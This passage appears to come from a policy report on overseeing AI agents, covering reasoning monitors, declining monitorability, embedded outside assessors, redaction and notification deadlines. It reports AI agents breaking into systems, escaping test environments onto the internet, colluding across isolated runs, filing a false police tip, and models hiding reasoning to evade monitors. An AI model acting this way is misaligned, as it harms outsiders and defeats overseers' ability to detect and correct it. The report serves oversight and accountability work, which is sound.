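| A research model breaks into a company's application | Catches it, probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it | Flags nothing |

In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor treated the actions as allowed because the model kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Without the reasoning, the same actions looked suspicious. In the second case, the actions looked like an ordinary exercise, and only the reasoning showed otherwise.

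An operator should therefore run the monitor both ways and have a person read any transcript that either version flags. In the earlier example, this could double the false alarms to 18,400 and the reading time to about 3,100 hours. To reduce the reading time, the operator could begin with the transcripts on which the two versions disagree most, since reasoning that makes suspicious actions look innocent is a warning sign.

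#### Visible reasoning is becoming less useful

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that monitorability is declining, based on tests of new models before their release. Recent models can solve harder problems than earlier models could without writing out the steps, and they are better at keeping particular things out of their written reasoning when instructed to. When told to escape from weakly protected simulated environments, they also more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

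Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical paper behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

The researchers told the models to leave things out of their reasoning, so the tests do not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, reports that models still have trouble keeping something out of very long reasoning, and that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute considers monitoring useful and does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

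A transcript from a newer model may explain less than an equally long one from an older model. Record keepers then have to rely more on the record of the agent's actions and on records the agent cannot influence, such as the mail server's log or the police website's list of tips.

### Outside readers

So far, developers have searched agents' records themselves, decided what counts as severe, and written the reports. Outsiders have begun to read the same records, but under conditions the developers set.

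METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face for OpenAI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A reviewer who judges each transcript separately can easily miss such coordination, because each transcript contains only one agent's share. The scan also has to look for links between runs, such as many agents reading and writing the same file.

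For the Claude break-ins, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The investigation was to last eight weeks initially and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that anyone can check its analysis. In July it said it could not release the other incidents' transcripts without putting the affected organisations at risk.

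Both companies have since made outside access more permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

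Anthropic has already used its right to redact to withhold important evidence from the public. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) concluded, partly from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which assessed how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

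Some redaction is unavoidable, because a transcript of a break-in can contain working passwords, personal data and a description of a weakness the victim has not yet repaired. But a developer can also call something confidential because it is embarrassing, and the public can't tell which reason applies. Assessors could reduce much of this problem by stating, for each conclusion, whether the redacted material supports it, weakens it or has no bearing on it. METR did something similar in October, when it told readers whether the withheld examples supported or weakened the conclusions.

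Unlike bank examiners, who work for an authority that can order a bank to change, METR can only publish what it finds. Embedded assessors also have no duty to the strangers an agent affects. If an assessor found another false tip in the transcripts, the developer would still decide whether to tell the police.

### How long detection and notice took

The delays are easiest to judge next to the deadlines that apply to cars and trading:

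| | From the event to its detection | From detection to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude break-ins from April 2026 onwards | Up to nearly four months | Three days, for the organisations Anthropic could reach |
| Claude break-in of January 2026 | About seven months | By 9 September, after discovery in August |
| False tip to the police | More than two months | 19 days at most |
| US car crash with automation engaged | No deadline | Five days to tell the regulator, for serious crashes |
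| Algorithmic trading in the EU | Five seconds to raise an alert | The alert goes to the firm's own staff |
| US share orders | None needed, because firms report every event | By 8 a.m. the next day, to the regulators' database |

In July, Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach in less than the five days a car manufacturer has to report a fatal crash, but it took much longer to discover that there was anything to report. A rule copied from the car industry would not speed up that discovery, because the five days begin only when the manufacturer learns of the crash. Under such a rule, an AI developer would face more deadlines the more thoroughly it searched its transcripts, and would never miss one if it never searched.

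Under the trading rules, the duty starts earlier, with noticing the problem. Anthropic has voluntarily moved in this direction. In August it introduced a monitor that checks its tests for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the monitor detects either, it blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. UK AISI also added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

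Such a monitor could have made a large difference in the most serious incident. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th. An alert when it first reached the internet would have left about 1,370 actions in which to stop it before publication.

Real-time blocking is harder when agents are supposed to be online, since the monitor has to distinguish a harmful form submission from thousands of legitimate ones. For those agents, an operator could give itself one day to review every action that changes something for an outsider, and five days from finding harm to notify the outsider.

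An operator should send the first notice before it can explain why the AI acted as it did. Anthropic told the organisations what had happened three days after it found out, but its explanation of why Claude had done it no longer held by September. The September analysis first stated that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems, and Anthropic corrected this to one a day later. A company that has to change its passwords needs the time of the break-in and the name of the system straight away, and the operator can send the rest later.
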